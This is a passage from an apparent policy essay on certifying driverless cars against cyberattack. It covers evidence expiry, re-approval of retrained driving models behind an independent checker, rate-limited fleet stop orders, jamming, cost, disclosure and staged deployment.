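An expiry date alone is a crude rule, because an attack method published the day after a test can make the result obsolete. A better rule would combine a fixed limit, such as one year, with events that make the evidence expire early. These could include a published attack on a comparable system or a new AI model that makes attacks much easier. In Assurance 2.0, each such event would add a defeater to the case, and the manufacturer would have to answer it.

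The argument against expiry is that if lapsed evidence automatically suspended an approval, an attacker or a competitor could halt a fleet already on the road by publishing a paper. The manufacturer should instead get a short period to repeat the test, during which the authority could restrict the fleet, for example by keeping it off motorways. With that safeguard, expiry is worth adopting, and it is inexpensive where the tests run in simulation.

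### Re-approval after retraining

A separate checker eases the conflict between re-approving every retrained model and releasing fixes quickly. Subclaims 2 to 5 concern the checker, its inputs and its connections, none of which changes when engineers retrain the driving model. The evidence for them therefore stays valid, as does the analysis of the envelope under subclaim 1. The manufacturer only has to repeat the tests of how the model drives within the envelope, including under attack, and measure how often the checker intervenes. A model that triggers more interventions than its predecessor may be more dangerous even if the car never leaves the envelope, because each intervention can stop the car in traffic.

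Authorities could therefore let a retrained model that passes the agreed attack tests skip a new approval, but only if the car has an independent checker. Any change to the checker, its sensors or its limits would still need a full new approval. This rule would give carmakers a commercial reason to build a checker.

### A safe stop that an attacker cannot trigger across a fleet

No design can prevent every unwanted stop, because someone can always step in front of a driverless car. But a manufacturer can limit how many cars one remote action stops, and where. A testable claim would be that no single remote action can stop more than ten cars a minute where they would block traffic.

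Suppose an operator has 500 cars, and each car obeys a stop order only if the operator's server has signed it digitally. An attacker who controls the server could get around a second approval for large orders by sending 500 orders for one car each. But if a separate device holds the key and signs at most ten of these orders a minute, stopping all 500 cars takes 50 minutes, which gives staff time to notice. A faulty update might require an emergency stop, so a second key, held by someone outside the control room, could authorise an order to the whole fleet.

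If cars stop whenever they lose their mobile connection or satellite position, an attacker can stop every car in an area by jamming the signal. Without either signal, an ADS should still be able to finish its trip, or at least reach a place where it blocks nobody. Aviation's definition of electronic attack leaves out jamming, but a definition for driverless cars should include it.

These measures also reduce safety in some ways. Cars that continue without a connection cannot receive help, and the limit on stop orders delays some justified stops. For a fleet of a few dozen cars, the danger of a mass stop may be too small to justify the extra equipment.

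### Cost and secrecy

The most obvious objection to these proposals is the work and money they require. Chen and Elizebeth's structure needs at least 150 subcases before anyone adds a defeater, and the full diagram becomes so large that Chen and colleagues built spreadsheets to manage the material. A manufacturer would also have to pay outside attackers and repeat the work when evidence expires.

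The cost per car depends greatly on fleet size. If an outside attack test cost $2 million, it would add $20 per car in a fleet of 100,000, but $4,000 per car in a fleet of 500. The danger grows with the fleet, so larger fleets could be tested more thoroughly. A small operator could begin with the five subclaims about steering and braking, which matter most for preventing injuries.

Carmakers also have good reason to keep attack evidence secret, since a list of defeaters they have accepted but not removed would help an attacker. UL 4600 does not require a company to show its safety case to anyone outside, and the assessment report covers how far the company has conformed to the standard, not the contents of the case. This protects the evidence but leaves the public and other authorities with little to judge.

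Aviation handles disclosure better. The FAA publishes the special conditions for an aircraft and invites comments on them, while the manufacturer submits its risk assessment to the agency. Car authorities could similarly publish the claims that a manufacturer must support, the date of the last attack test, the access the testers had and the number of days they spent. They would keep the details of any weakness confidential.

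### No natural end point

The ASIL D hardware target gives engineers a stopping point, but there is no equivalent for attacks. Critics can fairly object that a manufacturer could go on answering defeaters forever, and that an authority could refuse approval indefinitely by raising new ones.

The authority can avoid this by fixing the stopping rule before the work starts. For example, it could require the manufacturer to answer every published attack on comparable systems up to a certain date, and require outside testers to spend 100 working days without breaking any of the agreed claims. When both conditions are met, the argument ends until the evidence expires. The numbers would be partly arbitrary, but so is the choice of an acceptable accident rate per distance driven in SOTIF work. The approval should state that the system has passed a defined amount of scrutiny, not that its level of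 risk has been measured.

### Delay to cars that may already prevent crashes

If driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, every month of extra testing leads to injuries that the cars would have prevented. In the earlier illustration, 100,000 robotaxis avoid about 183 serious crashes a year, and an attack on their brakes causes about 420. Delaying the whole fleet by three months would mean about 46 more serious crashes, so the delay would be worthwhile only if the testing reduced the chance of such an attack by at least 11 percentage points (46 ÷ 420). Nobody can show that the testing would do this, which is a serious argument against holding back a finished fleet.

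But a company would build up to 100,000 cars gradually, and testers can work while the fleet is small. With 1,000 cars, the same attack would cause about four serious crashes. The ratio of benefit to harm is the same for both fleets, but hospitals could cope with four casualties more easily than with hundreds, and a small fleet is a less attractive target.

Salako and Muhammad describe a related method by Bishop and colleagues called "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys its vehicles in stages and each period of safe operation supports a somewhat stronger prediction about the next. The method suits ordinary failures, but for attacks a company would need new test evidence before each expansion. An authority could approve the first 1,000 cars on the manufacturer's own safety case, require outside attack tests before the fleet reaches 10,000, and require the limit on mass stops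 before it grows further. Testing would delay expansion, but the cars already deployed would go on preventing crashes.
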